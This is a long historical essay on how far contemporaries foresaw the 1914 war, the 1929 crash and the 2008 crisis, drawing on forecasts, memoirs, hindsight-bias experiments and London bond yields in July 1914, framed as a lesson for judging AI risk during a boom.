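# How well people foresaw 1914, 1929 and 2008, and what that teaches about judging AI risk during a boom

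## What counts as having seen a catastrophe coming?

The First World War, the Great Depression and the financial crisis of 2008 each followed a long period of growing wealth. All three were systemic catastrophes, meaning disasters that spread through the connections of a whole system, such as military alliances or bank loans. Historians and economists still disagree about how much people at the time expected. Their disagreement matters to anyone judging a danger while times are good, including those now assessing the risks of artificial intelligence.

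*Earning from History?* (Ferguson, 2008) reports that the world economy was highly integrated before 1914, with flows of labour, goods and capital at levels, relative to world output, that did not return until the 1990s. On June 28, 1914, a Bosnian Serb assassinated Archduke Franz Ferdinand of Austria-Hungary. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia a month later, and by August 4 Russia, Germany, France and Britain were also at war. *War Losses* (Prost, 2014) estimates that about 10 million soldiers died. No office registered civilian deaths caused by the war, and Prost regards the usual figures for them as supposition.

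The 1920s brought Americans cars, telephones and a craze for shares, which ordinary people could buy by paying about a tenth of the price and borrowing the rest. The Dow Jones index of leading share prices rose from 63 in August 1921 to 381 in September 1929, according to *Stock Market Crash of 1929* by Richardson, Komai and colleagues. It fell by nearly 13 percent on October 28 and nearly 12 percent the next day, and by the summer of 1932 it was 89 percent below its peak. According to the St. Louis Fed's *How Bad Was the Great Depression?*, the Depression that followed cut American output by 29 percent and put a quarter of the labour force out of work.

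The 2008 crisis ended the Great Moderation, the period from the mid-1980s in which output and inflation in rich countries varied little. Average American house prices more than doubled between 1998 and 2006, according to Weinberg's *The Great Recession and Its Aftermath*. Lenders turned subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with poor credit, into securities that investors bought. When house prices fell, losses on those securities spread through the banks, and in September 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy. American output fell by 4.3 percent. Households and nonprofit organisations lost about $14 trillion in net worth, according to Rich's *The Great Recession*.

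People study 1914, 1929 and 2008 together because they ended badly, which limits what the three cases can show. However widespread the optimism was before each one, they cannot show how often similar optimism was followed by no disaster. That requires a comparison with booms that ended harmlessly. They also cannot show how much likelier such optimism is before a disaster than before a quiet decade. They are still useful for finding out which parts of a catastrophe people foresaw and which they missed.

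### Five things to foresee

A person could have foreseen that a catastrophe would happen, when it would happen, by what mechanism, how severe it would be, or how far it would spread.

Someone can correctly predict that a crash is coming and still be wrong about its timing, severity or reach. An American in the summer of 1929 might have expected shares to fall without any idea of the month. Another might have sold everything in September without foreseeing the Depression, because the crash alone did not cause it. Richardson and colleagues describe the crash's effects as fading within a few months, with recovery apparently close by the autumn of 1930, until trouble elsewhere in the financial system turned a recession into the deepest slump in the country's history. Even someone who foresaw that slump could have misjudged how badly it would affect other countries. Econlib, an online economics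 library, describes it as shorter and milder in Britain, Canada and the Nordic countries, which had no banking crises like the American ones.

Ferguson's own record counts as a partial hit. From 2005 he warned in lectures and articles that investors were as complacent about war and terrorism as they had been before 1914. A financial crisis did begin in 2007, but as he admits, it came from subprime mortgages, and the fighting in Iraq and Lebanon in 2006 had hardly affected the markets. He was right that investors were too calm but wrong about what would cause the crisis, so no one could have used his warning to work out how large the losses would be or which banks they would hit. An investor who acted on it by hedging against a war in the Middle East would have hedged against the wrong risk.

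### Statements and forecasts

A prediction counts as evidence only if someone stated it or bet money on it before the event. Three kinds of evidence meet that test: dated statements, numerical forecasts and market prices.

Dated statements, such as speeches, diary entries, letters and newspaper columns, are the richest kind of evidence because people can explain in them what they expect and why. Often they are the only evidence of the mechanism someone had in mind. But speakers may have reasons to sound calm, and they may say one thing and prepare for another. Montagu Norman, governor of the Bank of England, called war "as remote as the Millennium" in April 1935. By the autumn of 1936 he had secretly told officials to draw up a "war book", yet in January 1939 he still did not believe war would come that year. It is hard to say what he expected. Perhaps he thought war very unlikely but prepared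 for it anyway, as a central banker should.

Loosely worded warnings can also mislead. On September 5, 1929, the American forecaster Roger Babson told a business conference that "sooner or later a crash is coming". He didn't say when, so no year without a crash could have proved him wrong. Later writers quote him because a crash came within two months. They have much less reason to quote similar warnings from years when shares kept rising.

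Numerical forecasts are easier to judge. A forecaster who gives a probability and a deadline has said how confident he is, and others can score him afterwards. But a single outcome tells us little about whether a probability was right. Ferguson cites two estimates from the 2000s of the danger of nuclear terrorism. Richard Garwin, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, gave a 20 percent chance each year of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city. Matthew Bunn gave a 29 percent chance of a nuclear terrorist attack over ten years. Garwin's figure, if it holds steady, comes to about 89 percent over ten years. The next decade passed without such an explosion. Garwin's figure implied roughly a one-in-nine chance of that, so the outcome counts a good deal against him. It counts hardly at all against Bunn, who had thought it the likelier result.

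Economic forecasts mislead in a different way, because they usually give only a single central figure. An economist who predicts 3 percent growth hasn't said whether he thinks a 4 percent fall has a one-in-ten chance or almost none, and we need to know that to judge whether he saw a catastrophe coming. In 1937 the economist John Maynard Keynes went further, arguing that there is no scientific basis for calculating the probability of some events, such as a European war. If he was right, a precise probability for such an event is partly arbitrary.

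### Reading an expectation in a price

Market prices reflect the expectations of thousands of people who never wrote them down and who stood to lose money if they were wrong. Bond prices are the most useful, because a bond is a loan that investors can sell to one another.

Suppose a government bond pays £4 a year forever and sells for £100. Its yield, the annual return at the current price, is 4 percent. If investors begin to fear for that government, they will offer less for the bond, and at £80 the same £4 is a yield of 5 percent. Yields also rise and fall with general interest rates, so analysts subtract the yield of a bond that investors regard as nearly safe, which before 1914 meant the British government's consols. The difference is a risk premium, the extra return that investors demand for bearing a particular danger.

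That premium depends on the expected loss, which is the chance of a loss multiplied by the share of the money the lender would then lose. A 2 percent chance of losing everything and a 10 percent chance of losing a fifth both give an expected loss of 2 percent. A lender who can earn 3 percent safely would need about 5 percent on either loan to match that return, and most lenders want more than that for bearing the risk. So the yield alone does not show whether investors feared a large, unlikely loss or a smaller, more likely one. A small premium may mean that investors thought war improbable, or that they thought a war would cost them little.

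Ferguson points out that the price of a foreign government's bond also reflects the risk that the government defaults for reasons other than war, that its currency falls, or that it seizes investors' property. A war can also cause bondholders large losses without a default. Britain kept paying its debts through the First World War, but by 1920 inflation and falling bond prices had cost holders of its bonds 46 percent in real terms.

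Bond prices can reveal a good deal about what investors expected. German bonds began to fall in London almost from the day Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, and French bonds started falling in 1935. More than a year and a half before war broke out in September 1939, money was leaving London, although the *Financial Times* still firmly supported appeasement, the policy of making concessions to Hitler to keep the peace. Ferguson argues that investors priced in a second world war at least a year ahead, and perhaps as much as three. That seems plausible, though bond prices were also moving because the world was recovering from a depression in which many governments had defaulted or blocked the export of capital.

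Calm prices are harder to interpret. In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and financial markets scarcely moved. Ferguson gives several reasons. The public did not know how near the two sides were to fighting, and governments controlled the gold price and most movements of capital. Above all, businesses could not calculate the consequences of a nuclear war. Nor could a trader have collected on a correct bet that the world would end. Because the crisis ended peacefully, we still cannot show that the calm was a mistake, but it is poor evidence that the danger was small.

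### Hindsight bias

Dates matter this much because people's memories of what they expected tend to err in one direction. Once people know an outcome, they tend to think it was more foreseeable than it was, which is called hindsight bias. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003) reprints the classic 1975 experiment.

Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkas of Nepal. They also saw a list of four possible outcomes: a British victory, a Gurka victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group, the Before group, was told nothing more. For four After groups, the passage ended with a sentence saying which outcome had happened. Each After group was given a different outcome, so three of the four were told something false. All the students then divided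 100 percent among the four outcomes according to how likely each had been, given the passage.

The Before group put the chance of a British victory at 34 percent on average, while students who had read that the British won put it at 57 percent. The Before group gave a Gurka victory, which never happened, a 21 percent chance, and students who had read that the Gurkas won gave it 38 percent. Fischhoff ran six such trials with four outcomes each, and in all 24 cases the students who had read of an outcome rated it likelier than the Before group did, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Reading of an outcome also changed how relevant students found the evidence. The passage mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. In one class, students who believed the British had won rated that detail's relevance 5.8 out of 7, while those who believed the Gurkas had won rated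 it 4.1.

Students also could not ignore the outcome once they knew it. When Fischhoff told another class to answer as if they did not know what had happened, they still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points too high. A further class, asked to guess what uninformed students had answered, guessed 8.7 points too high.

When an event happens, it is reasonable to raise our estimate of how likely it was somewhat. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, give the example of an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue balls. After two draws of each colour, blue seems as likely as red on the next draw. If the fifth ball is blue, it makes sense to conclude that blue had been a little more likely than red. Similarly, the outbreak of a war is some evidence that war had been likely. The mistake is to revise our opinion without noticing, and so believe we had held the later one all along.

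The 1975 result is also less solid than its fame suggests. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of repeated experiments, lists three attempts to reproduce it. One succeeded, with 890 participants and a moderate average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. The other two failed. Seda and colleagues ran one of these with 431 Brazilians, and their *Hindsight Bias* (2025) reports no significant difference and a pooled effect of only 0.12. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham's *The hindsight bias* (1991) had earlier pooled 122 studies and found a real but small overall effect, a correlation of 0.17. Fischhoff's *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) still counts the bias as present in a wide variety of experiments and real-world settings, and adds that warning people about it makes no discernible difference. The bias probably exists and is modest on average,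 and a short passage about an obscure war is probably an unreliable way to produce it.

A test of memory is more relevant to judging claims of foresight. In 1972 Fischhoff and Beyth asked students to estimate the likelihood of various results of President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union, such as a meeting with Mao. After each trip, they unexpectedly asked the same students to recall their estimates. About three-quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. The share was 67 percent after two weeks and 84 percent after three to six months. The distortion was much weaker for events that had not happened.

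A memoir is that experiment without the original answer sheet. Its author usually writes years after the event, with a reputation to look after, and people who were badly wrong have less reason to bring the matter up. Nobody need be lying. A later "I knew" is weak evidence of what the writer expected unless a letter, a diary or a trade from the time bears it out. Historians are open to a similar error, and Ferguson complains that ninety years of work on the origins of the First World War have made it look highly probable, when well-informed investors in London had not seen it coming. (Their surprise does not prove that the war was unlikely, of course; they may have judged badly.)

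The same caution applies to the best-known picture of pre-war comfort. In a chapter that Standard Ebooks reproduces, Keynes described a Londoner who could order the products of the whole earth by telephone while sipping his morning tea in bed. He published it in 1919, after the war, so it is good evidence of how Keynes remembered the years before 1914 but much weaker evidence of what a Londoner in June 1914 thought would last.

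## What did statesmen, generals and writers expect before 1914?

Keynes described his Londoner five years after the war began, but many people wrote down their expectations before it. Novelists wrote about so many invasions of England that in 1909 the humorist P. G. Wodehouse had nine armies invade at once, so that "there was barely standing room" (quoted in Morgan-Owen, 2025, *Imagined War*). More serious writers disagreed about whether a general European war would come and what it would be like, and being right about one did not guarantee being right about the other.

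### Norman Angell and the case for calm

Norman Angell has become the standard example of a man who thought war impossible. In *The Great Illusion* (1910) he argued that conquest was no longer profitable. Angell, then production manager of the *Daily Mail*'s continental edition, reasoned that if a German army seized all the gold in the Bank of England, Germany would lose a thousand times more than it gained, because the financial system linking the two countries would collapse. The book sold over two million copies, according to Farrugia's *Failure of Imagination* (2013). Ceadel's *Angell, Ralph Norman* (2015) attributes its success partly to British conservatives, who hoped that Germans would read it and stop building warships.

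Norman Angell thought war was possible, and said so in print before 1914. When Serbia, Bulgaria, Greece and Montenegro went to war with Turkey in October 1912, critics accused him of having said it was impossible. Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the Royal Navy, mocked people who thought the danger of war an illusion, and the *Review of Reviews* ran an article on "The Débâcle of Norman Angell". Angell replied in *Peace Theories and the Balkan War* (Angell, 1912): "War is not impossible, and no responsible Pacifist ever said it was." The illusion, he explained, was that war brought benefits. Later in the book he called war "extremely likely" as long as people misunderstood what it could achieve. Wyne (2014), in *Disillusioned by the Great Illusion*, cites a letter of March 8, 1913, in which Angell used the same words about a war between Britain and Germany.

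Wyne reports that Angell said in 1914 that there would never be another war between European powers, but Wyne takes the remark from a modern article and gives no original source. Angell had written the opposite in his 1912 book, though he may still have said it, since Ceadel finds him notably inconsistent over his career.

Some of Angell's admirers took his book to mean that war was becoming unlikely. Lord Esher, a member of the Committee of Imperial Defence who promoted the book, lectured to senior officers on its thesis and told them that armed conflict "becomes every day more difficult and improbable", as Heilbrunn reports in *The case for Norman Angell*. Esher had added a step to the argument by inferring that war was unlikely because it would be ruinous. A ruinous war can still happen if the people who decide on it don't weigh the costs or don't believe the estimates. The American admiral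 Alfred Thayer Mahan raised this objection in 1912, arguing that the danger of war came mainly from the temper of the people, which "when roused, disregards self-interest". Angell replied that he had never reduced policy to one motive, and that nations would behave differently if they understood their interests better. Mahan's point has held up better, although in 1914 the disregard for costs came more from governments than from crowds.

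Other writers did predict peace. H. N. Brailsford, a left-wing British journalist, wrote in *The War of Steel and Gold* (1914) that Europe's frontiers were settled for good, except in the Balkans and perhaps on the edges of the Austrian and Russian empires. He believed there would be no more wars among the six great powers (Britain, France, Germany, Austria-Hungary, Italy and Russia). By August all of them except Italy were fighting, over a quarrel that had begun in the Balkans.

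The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace sent a commission to investigate atrocities in the Balkan Wars of 1912 and 1913. In his introduction to its 1914 report, the French senator Paul d'Estournelles de Constant wrote that the great powers were plainly unwilling to fight, since each had discovered that a rich country has the most to lose. He knew better than most people how savage a modern war could be, and like Esher he thought war unlikely because of the damage it would do.

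Others predicted war. In August 1912 the weekly *John Bull*, which claimed a million readers, called war with Germany inevitable and urged Britain to strike first. Lord Roberts, a retired field marshal who was campaigning for conscription, told a Manchester audience that year that Germany would attack the moment it was certain of winning. But when war came in 1914, Germany's generals were far from certain of winning, and they were willing to fight partly because they expected their chances to get worse.

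### Bloch's stalemate

Ivan Bloch, a railway owner and banker from Russian Poland, came closest to describing the war itself. His six-volume study appeared in Russian in 1898, and its 105 diagrams, maps and tables covered subjects ranging from the likely fall in Russian securities to the damage a bullet would do to a shinbone at 3,500 metres.

Bloch began his forecast with the rifle. Older bullets flew over soldiers' heads for most of their course, but a modern one would hit anything in its path for 660 yards, and he expected new weapons to nearly double that distance. Smokeless powder hid the man who fired and left him a clear view. Explosive shells would make it almost impossible to mass troops in the open. He predicted that attackers would die in such numbers that no army could win decisively, and the war would become "a kind of stalemate", with a long and increasing strain on each side's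 resources. Behind the lines, food prices would double, industry would stagnate and taxes would rise, until the social order was in danger. Farrugia can hardly imagine a more accurate picture of much of the fighting between 1914 and 1918.

Bloch misjudged how people would respond. He thought armies would learn to give up such attacks for good, but commanders were still trying to break through in 1918. He doubted that Parisians or Berliners would put up with doubled food prices for long, yet both endured more than four years of war.

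Bloch thought that great powers could no longer settle their quarrels by war, but that they might still start one. The historian Michael Howard summarises his thesis as saying that war between great states had become impossible "or, rather, suicidal". Bloch described armies that would attack "thinking that they are fighting under the old conditions", and he warned of "a catastrophe which would destroy all existing political organisations". His English publishers brought out a single volume titled *Is War Now Impossible?*, and many readers took him to mean that war could not happen.

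Bloch's book impressed Tsar Nicholas II enough that he backed the first Hague peace conference, in 1899. But most German officers considered Bloch a dilettante, and the military historian Hans Delbrück called the book amateurish. In Britain the Royal United Services Institution, a society for military debate, gave Bloch a hearing in 1901. One officer there, Major C. E. Webber, took the evidence seriously but doubted that any European power would rely on its neighbours' common sense. He predicted, more accurately than Bloch, that newspapers would stir people up and that people would ignore the proof that war had become too destructive.

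### The two Moltkes

Some of the soldiers who planned the war were as gloomy as Bloch. Field Marshal Helmuth von Moltke, who had led the Prussian army to victory over France in 1870, told the Reichstag in May 1890 that the next war might last seven years or even thirty, and declared woe to the man who first set Europe alight. He was 89, had retired two years earlier, and had been less cautious in office. Stein, in 1914-1918-Online's *Armaments and War Planning in Their Political Dimensions*, records that Moltke came to regard a war against both France and Russia as inevitable, and asked Bismarck, the chancellor, for a preventive war in 1875 and again in 1887.

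His nephew, also Helmuth von Moltke, headed the General Staff in 1914. He had inherited a plan from Alfred von Schlieffen to destroy the French army in about forty days and then turn east against Russia. Schlieffen was convinced that the plan would work, but the younger Moltke, who refined it, became convinced that the war would be long. He dropped the planned march through the Netherlands so that a blockaded Germany could still import goods through a neutral neighbour. He also tried to build up long-term stocks of supplies, but the War Ministry blocked him because its officials thought that a modern economy was too delicate for a long war and that whichever side lost the first battles would give up.

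So the same army held both opinions, and Moltke, the sceptic, was in charge of the plan for a quick victory. Germany's enemies had more men and resources, and a long war would give them time to use both. If Germany could win only quickly, Moltke had to plan for a quick war, however unlikely he thought it. A war plan shows what a general hopes to make happen, which may be very different from what he expects. Moltke also believed that Russia's rearmament would ruin Germany's prospects by 1917 at the latest. In December 1912 he said of a future war, "the sooner, the better".

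In an essay in Afflerbach and Stevenson's *An Improbable War* (2007), Günther Kronenbitter found that Moltke and his Austrian counterpart, Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, agreed that a continental war would damage European civilisation for decades. Both kept preparing for it because they thought it was their duty.

Colonel Edward House, President Woodrow Wilson's closest adviser, got a similar impression when he visited Berlin. At the end of May 1914 he wrote to Wilson that militarism there had gone mad. He warned that unless someone acting for Wilson could bring the powers to an understanding, there would some day be an "awful cataclysm". War began two months later, but House had not predicted when it would come.

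### Durnovo's memorandum

The Tsar received the most detailed forecast in February 1914 from Peter Durnovo, a conservative who had helped suppress the 1905 revolution as interior minister. Durnovo's *Memorandum to Emperor Nicholas II of Russia* (1914) argued that Russia's ties with Britain were leading it into a ruinous war with Germany. Its predictions are specific enough to compare with events one by one.

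| Durnovo's prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| Russia, France and Britain would fight Germany, Austria and Turkey. | They did, with Turkey entering in the autumn of 1914. |
| The immediate cause might be a clash in the Balkans or a colonial incident. | It was a clash in the Balkans. |
| Italy would not fight beside Germany, and might join the other side if that side seemed to be winning. | Italy stayed neutral in 1914 and joined Germany's enemies in 1915. |
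| Japan or America might join against Germany to seize a colony. | Japan did so in August 1914. America entered in 1917, for other reasons. |
| Britain would do little on land and France would stay on the defensive, so Russia would bear the main burden. | Britain raised an army of millions, and France attacked in the first weeks. |
| Russia had too few heavy guns, machine guns and railways, and depended too much on foreign industry. | Russian armies ran short of shells and retreated across Poland in 1915. |
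| After defeats, parliament would turn on the government, agitators would promise land, and neither the army nor the liberals could stop a social revolution. | Events in 1916 and 1917 broadly followed this course. |
| A defeated Germany would suffer upheavals almost as grave. | The monarchy fell in November 1918, but a parliamentary republic survived the risings that followed. |
| Rivalry between Britain and Germany would be the root of the war. | The war began between Austria-Hungary and Serbia. |

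The last row contains the most serious error, because Durnovo built his advice on it. He wanted Russia to abandon Britain and make friends with Germany because he thought the British were looking for allies to help them destroy Germany, their commercial rival. But the worst of the naval race was over by 1914. Michael Epkenhans, another contributor to *An Improbable War*, argues that Britain had won it, not least because the German navy had run out of money, and that the rivalry did not set off the war. Britain entered after Austria-Hungary, Germany, Russia and France. Better relations with Germany might still have kept Russia out of the war, though not for the reason Durnovo gave.

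His account of the revolution was remarkably good. He had seen defeat by Japan and unrest at home come together in 1905. He expected the liberals to weaken the government and then lose control of a population that wanted land more than political rights. But he overstated his case by calling a purely political revolution impossible in Russia. The liberals and moderate socialists who took over in early 1917 held on for about eight months before the Bolsheviks overthrew them. He also expected a "stubborn" war on an unprecedented scale, but did not say how long it would last.

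The forecast is so accurate that a reader may wonder whether it was written after 1917. The émigré writer Mark Aldanov investigated and concluded that the memorandum was genuine. The historian Dominic Lieven judged in 2015 that it had no visible effect on Russian policy. To act on it, Nicholas and his ministers would have had to reverse their foreign policy on the word of a man who had long opposed it, without knowing which of his predictions would turn out to be right.

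### Did people think war probable?

Historians long wrote that Europeans expected war and, in some places, welcomed it. Morgan-Owen explains that memoirists reinforced this picture after the war by blaming the public mood for pushing politicians into it.

Holger Afflerbach, who edited *An Improbable War* with David Stevenson, took the opposite view. He argued that if Europe's leaders had believed war was unavoidable, they would have expected the assassination at Sarajevo to lead quickly to fighting, but the outbreak took them completely by surprise. They thought that nobody would risk such a catastrophe, and that the great armies facing each other made it even less likely. Some statesmen were so sure of peace that they took risks they would otherwise have avoided. In Afflerbach's view, the war came partly because people thought it would not. A French schoolbook from before 1914 told pupils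 that "war is not probable, but it is possible." Other essays in the book describe similar surprise at the outbreak in Japan and the United States.

Surprise at the war's outbreak doesn't reliably show that someone had thought war unlikely, though. A diplomat who saw an even chance of a general war within ten years would have been very pessimistic. But at a constant monthly risk, that is only about 1 chance in 170 in any particular month, so the outbreak would still have startled him. Afflerbach's better evidence is that many leaders seem not to have raised their estimates sharply in the five weeks after the assassination, when an attentive pessimist should have done so.

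Stein describes a growing fatalism in the German General Staff, whose officers considered an imminent war inevitable. Other contributors to *An Improbable War* disagree with Afflerbach about the causes. Paul Schroeder argues that by 1914 the rules of international politics had become so brutal that war was essentially unavoidable, and John Röhl argues that Germany's leaders started it deliberately. If Röhl is right, a few people in Berlin expected the war because they intended it, though its size may have surprised them. Afflerbach's thesis seems most convincing for the civilians who made the decisions and least convincing for the German staff officers.

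### What the earlier crises taught

Leaders had reason to expect a settlement in July 1914, because they had settled every crisis between the great powers since 1905 without going to war with each other. In 1905 Germany challenged France's growing control of Morocco, and a conference at Algeciras the next year largely favoured France. In 1908 Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia. Russia protested, but it was still weak from the war with Japan and gave way under German pressure. In 1911 Germany sent a gunboat to Morocco, then left the country to France in exchange for some territory in central Africa. During the First Balkan War, Serbia demanded a port on the Adriatic, and Austria-Hungary and Russia both began to prepare their armies. Ambassadors meeting in London settled the dispute without giving Serbia a port.

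That last crisis frightened people at the time. In an editorial that Angell reprinted in 1912, *The Times* predicted that Englishmen would learn "with amazement and incredulity" that war was possible over such a question, and warned that the nations were drifting into it blindly. The war it warned of did not come that winter, so a reader who remembered the editorial in July 1914 would have had some reason to discount a similar warning.

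In *An Improbable War*, Friedrich Kiessling argues that historians have concentrated on what raised tension before 1914 and neglected the efforts to reduce it. He suggests that the success of those efforts may have made statesmen less careful. Compromise had ended the previous crises, so they may have assumed that it would end the crisis of 1914 too. Afflerbach also sees at least as much evidence that the war scares led people to trust negotiation as that they led people to expect war.

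These crises were weak evidence that peace would last, because each settlement changed the conditions for the next. They had ended when one side backed down, and backing down made a government look weak. After the second Moroccan crisis Germany's chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, decided to strengthen the army, and laws of 1912 and 1913 greatly enlarged it. Russia was rearming as well. By July 1914 neither Austria-Hungary nor Russia was willing to look weak by doing nothing. Someone who counted only the outcomes would have seen four crises resolved and missed the growing reluctance to give way.

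In July 1914, some people were preoccupied with other troubles, and some expected any war to stay local. The British cabinet spent most of the month on Ireland, where it feared civil war over home rule. The Ulster Volunteer Force, which opposed home rule, had some 100,000 men in 1913. Newspapers in Wales gave Ireland far more space than Europe. In Russia, where 1.3 million workers had gone on strike since January, some observers expected a revolution before any war. Serbia's generals were busy with Albanian raids into Kosovo and Bulgarian rebels in Macedonia. Officials in Berlin spent much of the month expecting any fighting to stay between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, and for a few days in mid-July the British foreign secretary was prepared to accept a war limited to those two countries. Morgan-Owen thinks the war might have stayed local if Austria-Hungary had acted faster.

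### Did they expect a short and popular war?

The old picture had two other parts: cheering crowds, and generals who promised victory in a few months. Historians have revised both.

Crowds gathered in Europe's capitals in the last days of peace, but many people came for news, and some were frightened. About 750,000 members and supporters of the German Social Democratic Party joined protests against the war in late July. British men did not rush to enlist until almost a month after their country entered the war. Roger Chickering, who studied the German city of Freiburg for *An Improbable War*, warned against treating that summer's scenes as proof that enthusiasm had made war likely. Some of the enthusiasm was real, particularly among the urban middle classes, but it is much harder to show that it influenced the people who decided on war.

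In the 1970s and 1980s, historians reached a consensus that Europe's leaders had wrongly expected a short war, a belief known as the "short war illusion". They pointed out that every army planned to attack and seek a quick decision. Morgan-Owen replies that planners favoured attack for other reasons. Joseph Joffre, the French commander, meant his opening offensives to pin down German troops while Russia advanced in the east, and did not expect them to win the war. Britain's leaders agreed with little debate to raise a mass army that could not be ready before well into 1915. In mid-August Churchill proposed warships that would take months to build, and asked to review the programme after the first half-year of war. Morgan-Owen also says the phrase "over by Christmas" caught on as a reproach to men who had not yet enlisted.

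The British evidence is weaker than it looks because much of it dates from after the war began, when ministers already knew they were fighting Germany and were learning how large the armies were. Hopes for a short war were also common enough to affect policy. They led the Prussian War Ministry to refuse Moltke the stockpiles he wanted, and some people in France and Russia thought a British blockade could defeat Germany within four months. The revisionist argument is persuasive about the top army commanders, who mostly feared a long war even as they planned to avoid one, but less persuasive about everyone else.

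If the generals did fear a long war, their willingness to fight needs another explanation. Stig Förster suggests that German commanders risked it partly to keep their high social standing, which rested on their claim that they could win wars. Others, in Russia for example, were fatalistic and thought every alternative looked like weakness. Ignorance cannot explain why Italy, Romania and Bulgaria joined, because by then the fighting had shown what kind of war it was.

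## Did investors see the war of 1914 coming?

Investors who feared a European war could sell their government bonds, so if many expected one before 1914, bond prices should have fallen. Ferguson finds almost no sign of this in London until the last week of July 1914.

### Calm after 1880

Before 1880, Austrian, French, German and Russian bonds tended to swing violently on political news in London, the world's biggest bond market. Ferguson (2006), in *Political risk and the international bond market*, measured how prices there responded to political events between 1843 and 1914, and found a much weaker response after 1880. The crises over Morocco and the Balkans in the decade before the war hardly moved prices.

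Yields on the bonds of the other great powers, which made up about half the foreign government debt quoted in London, declined steadily after 1880. Ferguson reads this decline as a sign that investors saw less political risk. By 1913 only Greece and Nicaragua had bonds in London that yielded more than 2 percentage points above British consols. The gap between foreign bonds and consols had narrowed partly because the yield on consols had risen by more than a percentage point from its record low of 2.25 percent in 1897.

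Investors had grounds for some of this confidence. *Financial Globalization and Emerging Market Bond Prices*, a study of the poorer borrowers, attributes part of the fall in their risk premiums to better economic fundamentals. Much of the fall remains unexplained, but the study considers whether creditors had also gained better protection before turning to overconfidence as an explanation.

Investors could accept a small premium and still think a great war possible. On June 5, 1914, German bonds yielded 3.90 percent and consols 3.38 percent, a gap of about half a percentage point. A 1 percent chance each year of a war that would cost bondholders half their money would justify that gap by itself. At that rate, the chance of war within ten years is nearly one in ten. The gap also had to cover every other risk of lending to Germany, so investors probably thought war less likely than that, or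 less costly.

### The last eight weeks of peace

Ferguson took weekly yields from *The Economist* for the period just before the war. They are in percent a year, and a rising yield means a falling price.

| 1914 | Britain | France | Germany | Russia | Austria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 5 | 3.38 | 3.49 | 3.90 | 4.13 | 4.71 |
| June 12 | 3.39 | 3.49 | 3.90 | 4.13 | 4.82 |
| June 19 | 3.34 | 3.55 | 3.90 | 4.13 | 4.82 |
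| June 26 | 3.33 | 3.59 | 3.90 | 4.13 | 4.71 |
| July 3 | 3.31 | 3.58 | 3.90 | 4.13 | 4.65 |
| July 10 | 3.30 | 3.62 | 3.92 | 4.13 | 4.65 |
| July 17 | 3.29 | 3.62 | 3.92 | 4.13 | 4.94 |
| July 24 | 3.33 | 3.69 | 3.95 | 4.13 | 5.00 |
| July 31 | 3.55 | 3.64 | 4.11 | 4.24 | 5.13 |

The yield on Austrian government debt fell in the week of the assassination at Sarajevo on June 28, which means investors were slightly readier to hold that debt after the murder of the heir to the throne than before it. Richard Roberts, a historian of the City of London, explains that diplomats had defused a Balkan crisis in each of the previous three summers. On July 5 the Kaiser privately promised Austria-Hungary his full support against Serbia, even if that meant war with Russia. Investors in London did not know this, and the price of consols kept rising for nearly two weeks.

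The first clear movement came between July 10 and July 17, almost a week before Austria-Hungary sent Serbia its ultimatum. Austria's yield rose from 4.65 to 4.94 percent, which means the bond's price fell by about 6 percent. In 1899 Ivan Bloch, the banker who foresaw the stalemate, estimated that war would immediately send securities down by 25 to 50 percent. If investors agreed with him, a 6 percent fall means that they had raised their estimate of the chance of war by roughly 12 to 24 percentage points. But many of them may have had in mind only a war between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, and some may have sold for reasons that had nothing to do with war.

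German and Russian bonds hardly moved. On July 24, the day after the ultimatum, Russia's yield was the same as on June 5, and Germany's had risen by 0.05 percentage points. By the same arithmetic, investors had raised their estimate of the chance of a war involving Germany by only 3 to 5 percentage points.

Investors in Berlin and Vienna became alarmed sooner than those in London. On July 18 the Dresdner Bank, one of Germany's largest, sold securities and advised its clients to do the same. Sir Edward Holden, chairman of the London City and Midland Bank, described this to his shareholders as the first semi-official hint of a European war, according to *Germany's War Finance*, a 1915 newspaper report in Papers Past. He spoke six months into the war to an audience ready to believe in German plotting, so the sale is better evidence than his interpretation of it. The yields show that Austrian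 bonds had already fallen by July 17, so Dresdner was not the first to sell. The Irish Times' *In diplomatic circles the approaching crisis is considered grave* reprints a July 20 report from Vienna of a sharp fall on the stock exchange there.

The earliest mention Ferguson could find in English of any financial danger from the crisis is on page 19 of *The Times* of July 22. It said that worsening relations between Austria-Hungary and Serbia had depressed the stock market, and that brokers had turned their attention from Ulster "for the moment". The report from Vienna suggests that *The Times* was a day or two behind. On July 23 heavy selling began in Vienna, a few hours before Austria-Hungary delivered its ultimatum to Serbia. Standpoint's *Insider War Trading* (2014) suggests that the sellers had inside knowledge. That is plausible, though by then anyone in Vienna who read the newspapers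 had reason to sell.

### The crash before the war

The ultimatum changed investors' minds within days. The cost of insuring ships rose first, and then people across Europe tried to turn their assets into cash. Between July 20 and July 30, shares in the Canadian Pacific Railway fell 15 percent and shares in the mining company Rio Tinto fell 24 percent, according to the London Review of Books. The exchanges in Vienna and Budapest decided on Sunday, July 26, to close, and Berlin, St Petersburg, Amsterdam and Rome had followed by Wednesday. London and New York were the last large exchanges to close, on Friday, July 31, before Britain entered the war. The London exchange stayed closed until January 4, 1915, and New York did not return to unrestricted trading until April.

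Much of the damage spread through the bill of exchange, a written promise to pay a sum in sterling, usually within three months. An American merchant who bought silk in Japan could pay with such a bill, and a London merchant bank would guarantee it for a fee. About half of world trade depended on these bills. In the last week of July, foreign debtors suddenly found it hard to send money to London. The merchant banks, which would have to pay if the debtors didn't, stopped guaranteeing new bills. Debtors abroad normally bought new bills to settle their old ones, so even sound firms could no longer pay London what they owed.

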